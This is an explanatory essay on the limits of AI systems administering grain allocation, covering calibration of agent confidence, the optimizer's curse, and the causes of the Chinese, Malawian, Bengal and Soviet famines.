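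These studies used different tasks and ways of asking, so they cannot show a precise trend. The newest models may do better. *sudo L7* (2026) tested some of them on hard engineering tasks, but it did not measure confidence. The best model, Fable 5.2, passed 52% of its attempts. An agent with that success rate must be good at telling its correct work from its incorrect work to be safe on its own, because about half of what it delivers is wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found that training a small model to predict its failures cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12.

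The accuracy of an agent's confidence estimate also depends on when in the task it is made. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) tracked an agent's confidence as it worked and found it underconfident in the middle but overconfident in the last quarter, when a supervisor would be deciding whether to accept the result. The calibration error in that quarter was nearly twice the overall figure.

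### Conditions unlike the tests

Calibration measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another. Suppose the grain system is tested on 20 past years, including one drought year. Its forecasts are right 95% of the time in ordinary years and 50% of the time in the drought year, or about 93% overall. If it states 93% confidence in every forecast, it is well calibrated over the 20 years, but in the next drought, half of that year's forecasts will be wrong.

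A more capable model might learn more from those 20 years, but they would still include only one drought. It may also fail to lower its confidence enough when the work gets harder. When Suvarna and colleagues tested their three models on a harder benchmark, all three predicted less success, but their actual success fell further.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents generally coped well when tools failed or data formats changed, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently. A ministry could therefore make its system less accurate just by rewording a form, and might not think to retest after such a small change. The researchers recommend repeating tests over time to find out whether reliability has slipped as conditions change.

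The source of a system's information can also affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured how tools changed a small model's confidence in its wrong answers. Training it to use web search made it more accurate, but also raised its average confidence in wrong answers from 88% to 95% on one set of questions. With a tool that ran code, this confidence fell from 97% to 87% on one set of mathematics problems. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a program that fails to run gives a clear signal, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. The experiment used a much weaker model than those now in use. Still, a grain system would be closer to the search case, because it would depend mostly on reports that it could not check by running anything.

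Granting an AI system authority can change the conditions under which it was tested. Farmers have no reason to mislead the system during a pilot, when its forecasts have no consequences, but they have a reason to hide some of their grain once the forecasts determine how much they must sell to the state. The ministry would then be relying on a calibration record from a time when farmers reported more honestly.

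### The optimizer's curse

An AI administrator usually picks the plan that looks best out of several, and this makes its expectations too high even if its estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the selection itself causes this, because every estimate contains some error and a plan is more likely to be picked if the error makes it look better.

Suppose the grain system compares ten allocation plans, each of which would actually leave 50,000 tonnes in reserve at the end of the winter. Its estimates are right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 20,000 tonnes. The plan that looks best will typically appear to leave about 81,000 tonnes. If the ministry exports the extra 31,000, only about 19,000 tonnes will be left in reserve.

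Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for plans of equal value with independent, normally distributed errors:

| Number of plans compared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement of the chosen plan | 0 | 0.56s | 0.85s | 1.16s | 1.54s |

The proof works even if the plans are not equally good. If A is the plan that looks best and T is the plan that really is best, then A's estimate is at least as high as T's, because the system chose A. A's true value is no higher than T's, because T is the best plan. A's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as T's. Since T's estimate is right on average, A's is on average either right or too high.

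The overstatement shrinks when one plan is clearly better than the rest. For three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler first reported an overstatement of 0.22s, which they corrected to 0.54s in 2007. The overstatement also shrinks when the estimates share the same errors. If all ten grain plans rest on one harvest forecast, a mistake in the forecast raises or lowers all ten estimates together and gives no plan an advantage, although a bad forecast then spoils all ten plans.

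Better models do not necessarily remove the curse, because they can also consider more plans. Suppose a new grain system halves the errors, from 20,000 tonnes to 10,000, but compares 1,000 equally good plans where the old one compared ten. It will overstate its chosen plan by about 3.2s on average, or 32,000 tonnes, which is about as much as the old system did.

The same thing can happen when a ministry chooses which system to buy. If ten equally good systems take a pilot test, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the top scorer will, on average, look about 4.6 points better than it is. Letting a system act only when its confidence is above a threshold creates a similar bias, because estimates that are too high by chance are more likely to pass. This may explain part of the gap in Khaitan and colleagues' mathematics study, where the model attempted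 only problems it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving.

A ministry that checks every estimate, including those for the plans it rejected, could therefore find no bias and still see the plan it chose fall short of its estimate each year. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what was already known about similar plans. Suppose similar plans usually leave 50,000 tonnes, and the system's errors are about as large as the real differences between plans. The ministry should then lower an estimate of 80,000 tonnes to 65,000, halfway to the usual figure.

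Ben-Haim objects that someone has to know these probabilities in advance. A welfare office that decides thousands of similar claims a month could estimate them from past results. The grain ministry carries out one national plan a year, so after a decade it would have ten results, some from before the system's last upgrade.

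## How fixed grain quotas turned a poor harvest into famine in China

Between 1959 and 1961, famine killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people in China, more than any other famine in history. Most of the dead lived in the countryside, where the food was grown. The harvest had fallen, but it was still large enough to keep everyone alive. Many people starved because the government set its quotas for collecting grain before the harvest and did not lower them when the harvest was poor.

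The famine is relevant to AI administration because a government ran a routine procedure on wrong estimates, with no step to correct them in time. It can show how such an error kills people, but because no AI was involved, it isn't evidence of how likely an AI system is to make one.

### The procurement cycle

The famine came during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to industrialise China at great speed. By then the central government controlled nearly all of the country's food. It had merged farms into collectives, banned private grain stores and private trade in grain, and stopped peasants from moving elsewhere. It obtained grain through *procurement*, the state's compulsory taking or purchase of grain from those who grow it. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, describe how this worked each year:

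1. At the start of the year, the central government estimated each province's coming harvest from past harvests. It set a quota that would take everything beyond what the villages needed for food and seed.
2. Each province divided its quota among its prefectures, and each prefecture divided its share among its counties.
3. In October and November, after the harvest, the collectives delivered the amount they owed, even if that left them with too little to eat.
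4. The state used the grain to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and fill its reserves.
5. Officials measured the harvest and updated their estimates. An accurate count often took more than a year, so quotas usually rested on harvests at least two years old.

The 1959 quotas were therefore based on harvests from 1957 or earlier, when output was still growing. In the 19 provinces that Meng and colleagues studied, the harvest was 279 kg per person in 1957 and 246 kg in 1959.

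Villagers ate in communal kitchens, and when the kitchens ran out of food, they could neither buy grain nor leave for a county that had some. Many local leaders had delivered their full quota because they feared punishment or trusted the state to send food back if they ran short, as it had done before. With the grain markets closed, the government also could not detect a shortage from rising prices, as Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) point out in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*.

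One purpose of fixing quotas in advance was to remove village leaders' incentive to underreport their harvests. They knew far more about their harvests than Beijing did, and if quotas had followed their reports, they could have kept more grain by reporting less. Fixed quotas also suited a small bureaucracy, in which a committee of about seven people made nearly all procurement decisions. A ministry with an AI forecasting system could favor fixed quotas for the same reasons.

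### Enough food on average

Meng and colleagues used official figures, which Chinese statisticians had corrected after Mao's death, to work out how much food the villages had left after the state took its share.

| Harvest year | Harvest in 19 provinces (million tonnes) | Share the state took | Calories left per rural person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 133 | 15% | 2,802 |
| 1958 | 142 | 19% | 2,842 |
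| 1959 | 123 | 24% | 2,329 |
| 1960 | 106 | 19% | 2,168 |
| 1961 | 101 | 16% | 2,080 |

"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" estimates that preventing high mortality required an average of 804 calories per person per day, across all ages, while heavy labour and healthy child development required 1,871. The 1959 harvest had to last through the deadliest months of the famine, in early 1960. After the state took its share, the countryside still had almost three times the survival level on average. The state would have had to take 73% of the harvest to bring the average down to that level.

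The calculation doesn't deduct spoiled grain or the seed that villages had to keep, so people had less to eat than the table shows, but the margin is still large. Uneven distribution must therefore explain the famine, which fits the economist Amartya Sen's view that famines come mainly from failures of distribution. If nine villages have 2,500 calories per person and a tenth village has 700, people in the tenth starve even though the average is an adequate 2,320.

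The severity of the famine varied widely between counties. Meng and colleagues used the 1990 census to compare the number of survivors born in 1959–60 with the number born each year in 1954–57. The famine group was less than 14% as large as the earlier one in the worst-hit county, but at least as large in about 11% of counties.

### A worked example

The places that grew the most food tended to suffer most. To explain why, Meng and colleagues use the example of an imaginary country with two farming regions, A and B, and a city. Each of the three needs 100 tonnes of grain. In a normal year, A harvests 250 tonnes and B harvests 170. One year in five, both harvests are 20% smaller.

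The government wants everyone to have the same amount to eat on average. Allowing for the occasional bad year, it expects A to harvest 240 tonnes and B 163, which is about 134 tonnes each for A, B and the city. It therefore fixes A's quota at 106 tonnes and B's at 29, and sends that grain to the city.

| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
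| Left after a normal harvest (250 and 170) | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left after a poor harvest (200 and 136) | 94 | 107 | 134 |
| Poor harvest shared equally | 112 | 112 | 112 |

(The figures are rounded, so the third row adds up to 335 instead of 336.)

After the poor harvest, only A, the most productive region, goes hungry. The country has 336 tonnes of grain, enough to give each place 112, and sending 6 tonnes back from the city would feed A.

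A little algebra shows why A does worst. Each region keeps its harvest minus its quota, and the quota is the expected harvest minus the planned consumption. So:

food left = planned consumption − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

The part in brackets is the *production gap*. It is 40 tonnes in A and 27 in B, because the same percentage fall removes more tonnes from a bigger harvest. A is left with 134 − 40 = 94 tonnes, and B with 134 − 27 = 107. For the district under the imaginary AI grain system, the same formula gives 70,000 − 25,000 = 45,000 tonnes left.

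The planner in the example does not favour the city or wish A harm. A formal model in the 2010 version of Meng, Qian and Yared's paper gives the same result for a government that values everyone's welfare equally but cannot adjust its quotas to the harvest.

### Testing the explanation

Because officials widely exaggerated harvests during the Great Leap Forward, Meng and colleagues did not want to rely on reported figures. They estimated each province's harvest from its weather, land area, suitability for grain and rural population, using how these had affected harvests in other years. They then compared the estimates with deaths in the following year.

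In ordinary years, death rates were barely related to how much grain a province grew. In the famine years, a province that grew twice as much grain as another with the same population had about 10% more deaths. Similarly, among 511 counties, those with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors from the generation born around the famine.

The next step was to measure the production gap. Nobody has a full record of what the government expected, so Meng and colleagues took each province's harvest per person from two years earlier and added two years of growth at its recent average rate, g:

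expected harvest = harvest two years earlier × (1 + g)²

If a province harvested 300 kg of grain per person and that figure grew by 3% a year, the expected harvest two years later would be 318 kg. If the province harvested 280 kg instead, the gap would be 38 kg.

Between 1954 and 1964, death rates were about the same wherever the harvest met or beat expectations, and they generally rose as the harvest fell further short. During the famine, each extra kilogram of shortfall left villagers with about 0.7 kg less grain per person, compared with 0.5 kg in other years. With no shortfall, the model predicts about 10.3 deaths a year per 1,000 people, close to the actual average of 10.7 in the three years before the famine.

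Meng and colleagues then divided the extra deaths that the model predicts from the gaps by the extra deaths in the official records. The result was between 32% and 43%, depending on whether they allowed for differences in political zeal and for nationwide changes from year to year. Across the full range of death tolls, that share would be about 5 million to 19 million people.

The paper calls this a crude estimate. It includes deaths from relief that came too late as well as deaths from excessive quotas, because the two cannot be separated in the data. It also leaves out Sichuan, one of the worst-hit provinces, which has no death figures for 1958 and 1959.

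### False reports and a rejected warning

Local officials had good reason to report record harvests, since Mao promoted enthusiasts and punished doubters. Fan and colleagues describe a 1958 contest to "launch sputniks", the popular name for miraculous yields. In July, officials in Fujian claimed a rice yield of 3,275 jin per mu, or about 24 tonnes per hectare. By September, Guangdong was claiming about 450 tonnes per hectare, dozens of times what a good modern farm produces. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures overstated their grain output that year, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong).

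Later audits would have caught some of the exaggeration, but even a small exaggeration could do great damage. If the government in the worked example expects 10% more from both regions than it should, it raises the quotas to 116 tonnes for A and 32 for B. A poor harvest then leaves A with 84 tonnes, B with 104 and the city with 148. A's shortfall almost triples, from 6 tonnes to 16.

The false reports also helped reduce the next harvest. China's leaders began to worry about having too much grain, and Mao proposed planting less. The area sown with grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. About 41 million workers, a fifth of the farm workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. China's net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes in 1959, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s.

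Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61% of the fall in grain output to excessive procurement and the diversion of resources from farming to industry. Taking too much grain one autumn reduced the next harvest because hungry people could not farm as well. The estimate depends heavily on the method, and an earlier version of the study, by Mark Yuying An and co-authors, put the share at over 80%.

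It is harder to establish how much the central government knew. Fan and colleagues compared the grain that the central government moved between provinces with the grain that provincial officials sold back to their own villages. By 1959, officials in the provinces with the worst hunger were selling more grain back, but the central government did not start favouring those provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and the central government largely did not. Their conclusion assumes that central leaders would have acted had they known, but those leaders had already dismissed at least one clear warning.

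Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, toured the countryside in the spring of 1959 and warned Mao in a letter that peasants had less reason to work, that too many had left the fields and that officials were taking too much grain. Mao purged him in July at a party conference in Lushan. The autumn collection was still three months away, and Meng and colleagues think that lowering the quotas then could have reduced the number of deaths. The slow harvest statistics were therefore not the only obstacle to lowering them. Even an up-to-date forecast might have changed little, because the government treated bad news as disloyalty.

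Provincial leaders' ambition may also have affected how much grain each province handed over. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared leaders who were full members of the party's Central Committee with alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. Provinces under alternate members had excess procurement about 3% higher, and Kung and Chen attributed 16.83% of the excess death rate to political rank. But the editors of the *American Political Science Review*, which had published the study, warned in 2023 that possible errors made its core findings unreliable and that the original data were unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, used a different method and still found that rank affected procurement, so the link between rank and procurement has more support than the 16.83% estimate.

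### The sparrow campaign

The government also damaged the harvest with a campaign to protect grain from sparrows. In 1955 farmers complained to Mao that sparrows ate their grain, and he added the birds to a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Chinese biologists objected that sparrows also eat the insects that destroy crops. One of them, Zhu Xi, pointed out that Frederick the Great had tried to wipe out sparrows in Prussia in 1744, suffered a plague of insects and had to bring the birds back. Mao went ahead, and in 1958 and 1959 people killed about two billion sparrows.

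In *Campaigning for Extinction* (2025), Frank, Wang and colleagues estimated how killing sparrows affected harvests. Nobody had counted China's sparrows before the campaign, so they used modern sightings, climate and soil to score how well each county suited the birds. They then compared harvests before and after the killing, using local histories that county committees had compiled decades later, when there was less reason to falsify the figures. Where the score was one standard deviation higher, the rice harvest fell by a further 5.3% and the wheat harvest by a further 8.7%. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to insect pests, did not suffer the same decline.

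By this estimate, the campaign caused about a fifth of the crop losses during the famine and 1.95 million deaths, or 6.5% of the total. No good records of insect outbreaks exist to confirm that insects were the cause, and the local histories have crop or other data for only 59% of farming counties. The higher death rates also appear mainly in 1960 and are not statistically clear when 1958 to 1961 are taken together using the full range of sparrow scores.

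The quotas made the damage worse. Counties that had lost more sparrows had smaller harvests, yet the government raised their quotas. Frank and colleagues think planners expected these counties to do better without the birds. As late as 1960, Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin said that the campaign had worked and that yields were growing steadily. The mistaken belief that killing sparrows would help crops had reduced the harvest and increased the amount the state took from it. An AI administrator could cause the same harm if it based quotas on the predicted benefits of its policies before checking whether they had worked.

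In this case Mao eventually listened to the scientists. They protested again at the end of 1959, and in March 1960 he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list. By then there were hardly any sparrows left, and China reportedly had to import 250,000 from the Soviet Union.

### How much each cause mattered

In *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Kasahara and Li (2019) tried to compare the main causes of the famine. They used county records of deaths, harvests and procurement from 1955 to 1963 to estimate how death rates depended on the food each county had left. They then calculated how many fewer people would have died in 1960 if each condition, by itself, had stayed as it was in 1957.

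| Cause | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas that did not adjust to the harvest and took more from productive provinces | 32–43% of famine deaths | Meng and colleagues |
| A more rigid procurement policy than in 1957 | 27% of excess deaths in 1960 | Kasahara and Li |
| A larger share of the harvest taken than in 1957 | 61% of excess deaths in 1960 | Kasahara and Li |
| A smaller harvest than in 1957 | 45% of excess deaths in 1960 | Kasahara and Li |
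| Higher grain exports than in 1957 | 15% of excess deaths in 1960 | Kasahara and Li |
| Worse weather than in 1957 | 10% of excess deaths in 1960 | Kasahara and Li |
| The sparrow campaign | 6.5% of famine deaths | Frank and colleagues |

These shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%. In the worked example, either 6 more tonnes of harvest or a quota 6 tonnes lower would have prevented region A's shortage, so each cause counts as explaining all of it. Exports and bad weather also overlap with the other causes, since exports are part of what the state took and weather is part of why the harvest was small.

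Kasahara and Li conclude that no single factor dominates. They also criticise Meng and colleagues' evidence for rigid quotas, because most of it comes from comparing 19 provinces with one another, not each province with its own record in other years. Lasting differences between the provinces could therefore explain part of the pattern. But Kasahara and Li's own county data show that procurement became more rigid during the Great Leap Forward and took a larger share from productive areas, and that this caused deaths.

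Their results also suggest that rigidity was only part of the problem with procurement. The state also demanded much more grain, taking 64 million tonnes in 1959, up from 46 million in 1957. A quota system with the same delays but smaller demands would have killed fewer people.

The studies also differ on how railways affected the famine. Kasahara and Li find that exports did more harm in counties far from a railway, and suggest that provincial governments found it harder to verify shortages there. Meng and colleagues find that, among equally productive counties, those nearer to railways and cities had fewer survivors, perhaps because their grain was easier to take away. The studies measure the famine differently, and both findings could be true.

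### Correction came late

The central government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large share of the deaths had occurred. It sent people who had recently moved to cities back to their villages, let families cook for themselves and grow sweet potatoes, and sometimes ignored illegal trade in food. These measures saved lives but could not rescue the 1960 harvest, because farmers were weak and had already eaten seed and unripe crops to survive.

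In 1961 the state finally sent large amounts of grain to the countryside. It used up 30 million tonnes of reserves and began to import more grain than it exported. Some of the food that could have saved people in 1960 had been in government storage, set aside for disasters.

After the famine, the government largely kept its quota system but took much less grain, about 10% of the harvest by 1965. Harvests per person fell by 5–10% several times in later years without causing another famine. In the worked example, if the government had asked A for 100 tonnes instead of 106, the poor harvest would have left 100 tonnes in A, 107 in B and 129 in the city, and nobody would have starved.

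With that margin, the city gets less grain in good years too, and China remained a net importer of grain for decades. The margin also cannot cover every shortfall. If harvests in the example fell by 30% instead of 20%, the three places would have only 294 tonnes when they need 300, so no quota could feed them all.

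## False estimates, ignored warnings and intent in other famines

False estimates and the punishment of people who questioned them both contributed to China's famine, so it is hard to say how much harm the estimates would have done alone. Three other famines help separate error from intent. Officials in Malawi seem mostly to have believed their own wrong figures. Officials in Bengal kept to a wrong explanation as the evidence against it grew. In the Soviet Union, Stalin kept taking grain after he knew that people were starving.

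| | Malawi, 2001–02 | Bengal, 1943 | Soviet Union, 1932–33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials believed | Root crops would more than make up for a poor maize harvest | The province had enough rice, but hoarders were hiding it | Harvests were growing, and peasant resistance explained any shortage |
| What was true | The root crop was much smaller than reported | Searches found almost no hidden rice | Ukraine's harvest had fallen by 61% in two years |
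| What they did | Sold the grain reserve | Denied the shortage and delayed relief | Kept collecting grain by force |
| When correction came | February 2002, as deaths peaked | From late October 1943 | Quota cuts from 1932, too small to prevent mass starvation |
| Deaths | 300 to 3,000 | 1.5 to 3.5 million | 5 to 10.8 million |

### Malawi's surplus on paper

Most Malawians live on maize. In February and March 2001, floods cut the maize harvest by 32%, to 1.7 million tonnes. The Famine Early Warning System (FEWSNET) forecast a maize shortfall of 273,000 tonnes. But the agriculture ministry also reported a large crop of cassava and potatoes. Once FEWSNET counted these, Malawi appeared to have a food surplus equal to 437,775 tonnes of maize. *The Malawi Famine of 2002* (Devereux, 2002) blames the inflated root crop estimate on poor methods, made worse by the ministry's wish to show that its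 campaign to diversify away from maize was working.

The country also had a grain reserve, run by an agency that had bought 167,000 tonnes of maize in 1999 with a commercial loan. By 2001 the maize was old and the agency was deep in debt. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) advised it to cut the reserve to between 30,000 and 60,000 tonnes. Instead the reserve fell from 175,000 tonnes in August 2000 to almost nothing a year later. The IMF later told Devereux that it had relied on "wrong information" about the harvest, and that its advice would have been correct if the information had been accurate. In a note on the website of SARPN, a southern African poverty research network, Rubey also defends the sales, partly because the 2001 production figures did not indicate a serious shortage.

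However, the ministry lowered its maize estimate three times during the season, while the agency was selling most of the grain. Revisions to an unbiased estimate are about as likely to go up as down, so three cuts in a row should happen only about one time in eight. The cuts were weak evidence of bias, but they were a reason to keep the grain until the harvest was in.

The sales were also hard to reverse. In August 2001 the government ordered 150,000 tonnes of maize from South Africa and expected 50,000 tonnes a month from October. Only about 15,000 tonnes a month arrived, because neighbouring countries were buying too and the floods that ruined the harvest had also washed away roads and railway lines.

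That same month, charities working in villages began warning of unusual rises in the price of maize. In October, Save the Children found that maize prices in one district had risen by 340% since January and that 40% of households had run out of food. It called for immediate action in November, but the government and donors refused because official statistics showed no shortage. They attributed the high prices to Malawians' "strong consumption preference for maize", although many people were leaving for cassava-growing areas to look for food. In January 2002, FEWSNET still reported a national surplus.

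Two nutrition surveys in Salima district finally convinced donors. They showed the malnutrition rate rising from 9.3% in December to 19% in February. The president declared a disaster on 27 February. By then prices were about five times their normal level, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The failure of early warning in Malawi in 2001*. Malawi already ran market surveys across the country, and a commentary published by SARPN calls it extraordinary that nobody treated the price rises of June to October as a warning.

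Not all of this was honest error. Nobody has explained what happened to some 60,000 tonnes from the reserve, which politicians and traders allegedly bought cheaply and resold after prices rose. *Malawi's first famine, 2001–2002* (Devereux and Tiba, 2007) suggests that some powerful groups may have had an interest in creating and prolonging the crisis. Donors were also quarrelling with the government over corruption, and several suspended aid in November 2001.

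The bad forecast explains only part of the famine. A drought in 1991–92 cut maize production to 800,000 tonnes, less than half the 2001 harvest, but caused far less suffering. At that time a state company still sold maize at affordable prices, and farmers could get subsidised fertiliser. By 2001 the country had lost most of this support, which might have limited the harm from a forecasting error.

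### Bengal's search for hidden rice

In 1943 Bengal was a province of British-ruled India and had about 60 million people. Japan had captured Burma the year before and cut off the rice Bengal bought there. To deny supplies to an invading army, officials removed rice from coastal districts and seized or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people. Fishermen and boatmen lost their livelihoods, and food became more expensive to transport. A cyclone and a plant disease then damaged the main rice crop in the west of the province.

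In February 1943 Bengal's agriculture minister announced that the province had grown 6.9 million tons of rice and needed 9.3 million. The price of rice jumped. A new provincial government took over in the spring and insisted there was enough food. *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* (Ó Gráda, 2010) describes how Delhi and London pressed the new government's food minister, H.S. Suhrawardy, into blaming hoarders. Suhrawardy later said that talk of a shortage would only have caused panic and raised prices. His worry was reasonable, since the February announcement had done that. But a government that denies a shortage has trouble organising relief for it. The Famine Inquiry Commission's *Report on Bengal* found that the province did not ask for a report on its districts until June, issued no detailed relief instructions until August, and never declared a famine.

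Officials continued to believe that people were hoarding rice despite several findings that should have changed their minds. In June, 30,000 temporary workers helped village committees search for rice. They found little, and Suhrawardy suggested that people had moved some of the rice "into jungles". When Bengal's governor reported that the search had found only 100,000 tons in large stocks, the viceroy, who headed the government of India, took the figure as evidence of how much rice was available. In August, 2,850 officers searched Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah and found about a month's supply. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 concerned rice.

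Other provinces could have helped, but they had closed their borders to protect their own supplies. Bengal was to receive 370,000 tons of rice in a year under a plan drawn up in Delhi, but it got 44,000 in the first seven months. In early June rice cost about five times as much in one Bengal market as in one in Sind, in the west of British India. The war cabinet in London also blamed hoarding, and in September it decided it could not spare ships to carry grain to India.

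The government corrected its response after a new viceroy, Lord Wavell, visited Bengal at the end of October and brought in the army to distribute food. A large harvest followed in December, but disease kept death rates high through much of 1944. The Famine Inquiry Commission estimated about 1.5 million deaths, while *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* (Siegel, 2018) gives 3.5 million.

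Amartya Sen made Bengal the best-known example of his *entitlement* theory of famine. A person's entitlement is the food they can get by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it as aid. If their entitlement collapses, people can starve even while shops are full. In Malawi in early 2002, casual farm work paid about 20 kwacha a day and maize cost 40 kwacha a kilogram in some villages, so a day's wage bought half a kilogram for the whole family. Sen argued that wartime inflation in Bengal raised the price of rice far beyond what rural labourers could pay. *Professor Sen's version*, a critic's summary, reports his claim that the province had more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine.

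Ó Gráda thinks food really was short. If traders had been hoarding a lot of rice, they would have sold it after the good December harvest, and prices would have fallen further than they did. He believes that Bengal could have coped with the shortfall in peacetime, and mainly blames the unwillingness to divert food from the war effort. But his regional figures partly support Sen. Crop losses were proportionately worst in western Bengal, yet nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths were in the east, where people relied more on rice from elsewhere.

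The harvest records are too poor to show how large the shortage was. Even a perfect harvest forecast would not have shown who could no longer afford rice.

### Error and intent in the Soviet famine

The Soviet state took grain from peasants to feed its cities and to pay for imported machinery. Ukraine's harvest fell from 23.2 million tonnes in 1930 to 16.8 million in 1931 and 9.1 million in 1932. The state took 7.7 million, 7.3 million and 4.2 million tonnes in those years, so its share rose from a third to almost half.

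The historians Davies and Wheatcroft (2006) argue in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33* that error played a large part in the famine. They describe leaders who expected a record harvest in 1931 and thought tractors would replace horses within a few years. During the 1932 harvest, Stalin still claimed that it was larger than the previous one. As the crisis became obvious, the government cut the grain quota for Ukraine's peasants in steps, from 5.83 million tonnes to 3.77 million by January 1933. It also reduced grain exports from 4.8 million tonnes to 1.8 million, and between February and July 1933 it made 35 secret decisions to send small amounts of food to the countryside. Davies and Wheatcroft found no evidence that Stalin set out to starve the peasants. They accuse him of "a crime of omission", because he refused to admit that his policies had failed and made no effort to get grain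 from abroad.

The economist Daron Acemoglu takes the opposite view in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, which uses the famine to argue that AI would not make central planning safe. Acemoglu writes that Stalin had "sufficient information" and used it to extract as much grain as possible, for political reasons and possibly out of a desire to devastate Ukraine, not because he failed to calculate the right allocation. If so, a better forecasting system might only have helped Stalin find more grain to take.

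The most detailed evidence comes from *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024), which corrects the exaggerated harvest figures using a secret government report and calculates how much grain people had left. After the 1932 harvest, rural Ukraine kept about 0.5 kg of grain per person per day, when it needed 0.778 kg by the Soviet government's own standard. If all the grain grown in Ukraine had stayed there, its rural and urban population would have had 0.79 kg per person per day. The other republics grew enough to feed themselves. The 1.8 million tonnes that the Soviet Union exported that year would have fed about 6 million people for a year at 0.778 kg a day.

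Markevich and colleagues compared 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Among provinces that grew the same amount of grain per person, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had higher death rates. They estimate that an entirely Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than one with no Ukrainians. The normal death rate was about 21 per 1,000. The pattern also appears among Ukrainians in Russia and Belarus. It does not appear in the famine of 1892 under the tsar, which makes it harder to attribute to Ukrainian farming or customs. The state also took a larger share of the harvest from Ukrainian areas, by up to 18 percentage points.

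They calculate that without this bias, 92% fewer people in Ukraine would have died of famine. This percentage is imprecise because their model accounts for only 1.5 million famine deaths in Ukraine, while other estimates range from 2.6 to 3.9 million. Researchers also still dispute the statistics; in *Counter-Reply to Naumenko on the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933*, Tauger rejects the evidence behind Naumenko's calculations.

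Bias against Ukrainians does not prove that Stalin planned the famine. The government's targets published in 1928 already left Ukrainian areas with less grain than other areas with the same production target, but they assumed harvests large enough that Ukrainians would still have had enough to eat. Markevich and colleagues therefore leave open whether the regime meant Ukrainians to starve from the start or chose to let them die when the harvest failed. They also suggest that prejudice and poor information could have worked together, since a government that distrusted Ukrainians would be quick to treat a report of a bad harvest as a trick to keep grain.

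One way to judge how far error caused a famine is to ask whether correct figures would have changed the decision. In Malawi they probably would have, since donors acted as soon as they had a survey they trusted. In Bengal they might have brought local relief forward, but Ó Gráda concludes that the war cabinet knew about the shortfall and chose not to act. False optimism helps to explain how the Soviet crisis began, but not why the government closed Ukraine's borders in January 1933 to stop starving peasants from leaving. Even Robert Conquest, long the best-known advocate of the view that Stalin caused the famine on purpose, told Davies and Wheatcroft in 2003 that Stalin had not purposely inflicted it but could have prevented it, and had put "Soviet interest" before feeding the starving.

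### Elections, newspapers and famine

In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He reasoned that famines are easy to prevent if a government tries, and that elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers force it to try. Sen points out on OUPblog that a famine usually threatens less than 10% of the population, too few to decide most elections. He puts so much weight on open public discussion because the rest of the population has to learn about the hunger and care about it.

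India is the main supporting case. It suffered repeated famines under British rule and has had no large one since independence. Besley and Burgess, whom Ó Gráda cites, found that Indian states gave more generous disaster relief where more people read newspapers and politicians had more to fear from voters. The Bengal famine of 1943 is another supporting case. The censors had shut down some nationalist newspapers, and the *Statesman*, Calcutta's leading English-language daily, repeated the official line for months and didn't publish its photographs of the starving until August.

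The counterexamples to Sen's thesis are less clear than either side suggests. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, points to a famine in Bihar in 1966–67, when India was already a democracy. Malawi had become a multi-party democracy in the 1990s, before its famine. Its activists and churches pressed the government to act, but foreign reporters arrived when people were already dying, and Devereux calls the media "a late indicator of distress, not an early warning". Sen's defenders can reply that a few thousand deaths are not a substantial famine, or that Malawi's democracy was not working properly. However, if they use such grounds to exclude every democracy that has a famine, no evidence could count against the thesis.

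Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) objects that Kenya has avoided famine since independence without being a democracy. Sen claimed only that democracy is enough to prevent famine, so Kenya does not contradict him. But its example means that something other than elections may explain part of the record.

The IMF and foreign donors in Malawi, and the war cabinet in Bengal, made decisions that affected whether people ate, but none of them had to face those people in an election. This is easy to overlook when applying the thesis.

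### What would change with an AI administrator

The people who report to an AI administrator still have careers to protect, even though the AI does not. Malawi's agriculture ministry would have had the same reason to exaggerate the cassava crop if it had been reporting to an AI system, and a system that relied on the ministry's figures would have calculated the same surplus.

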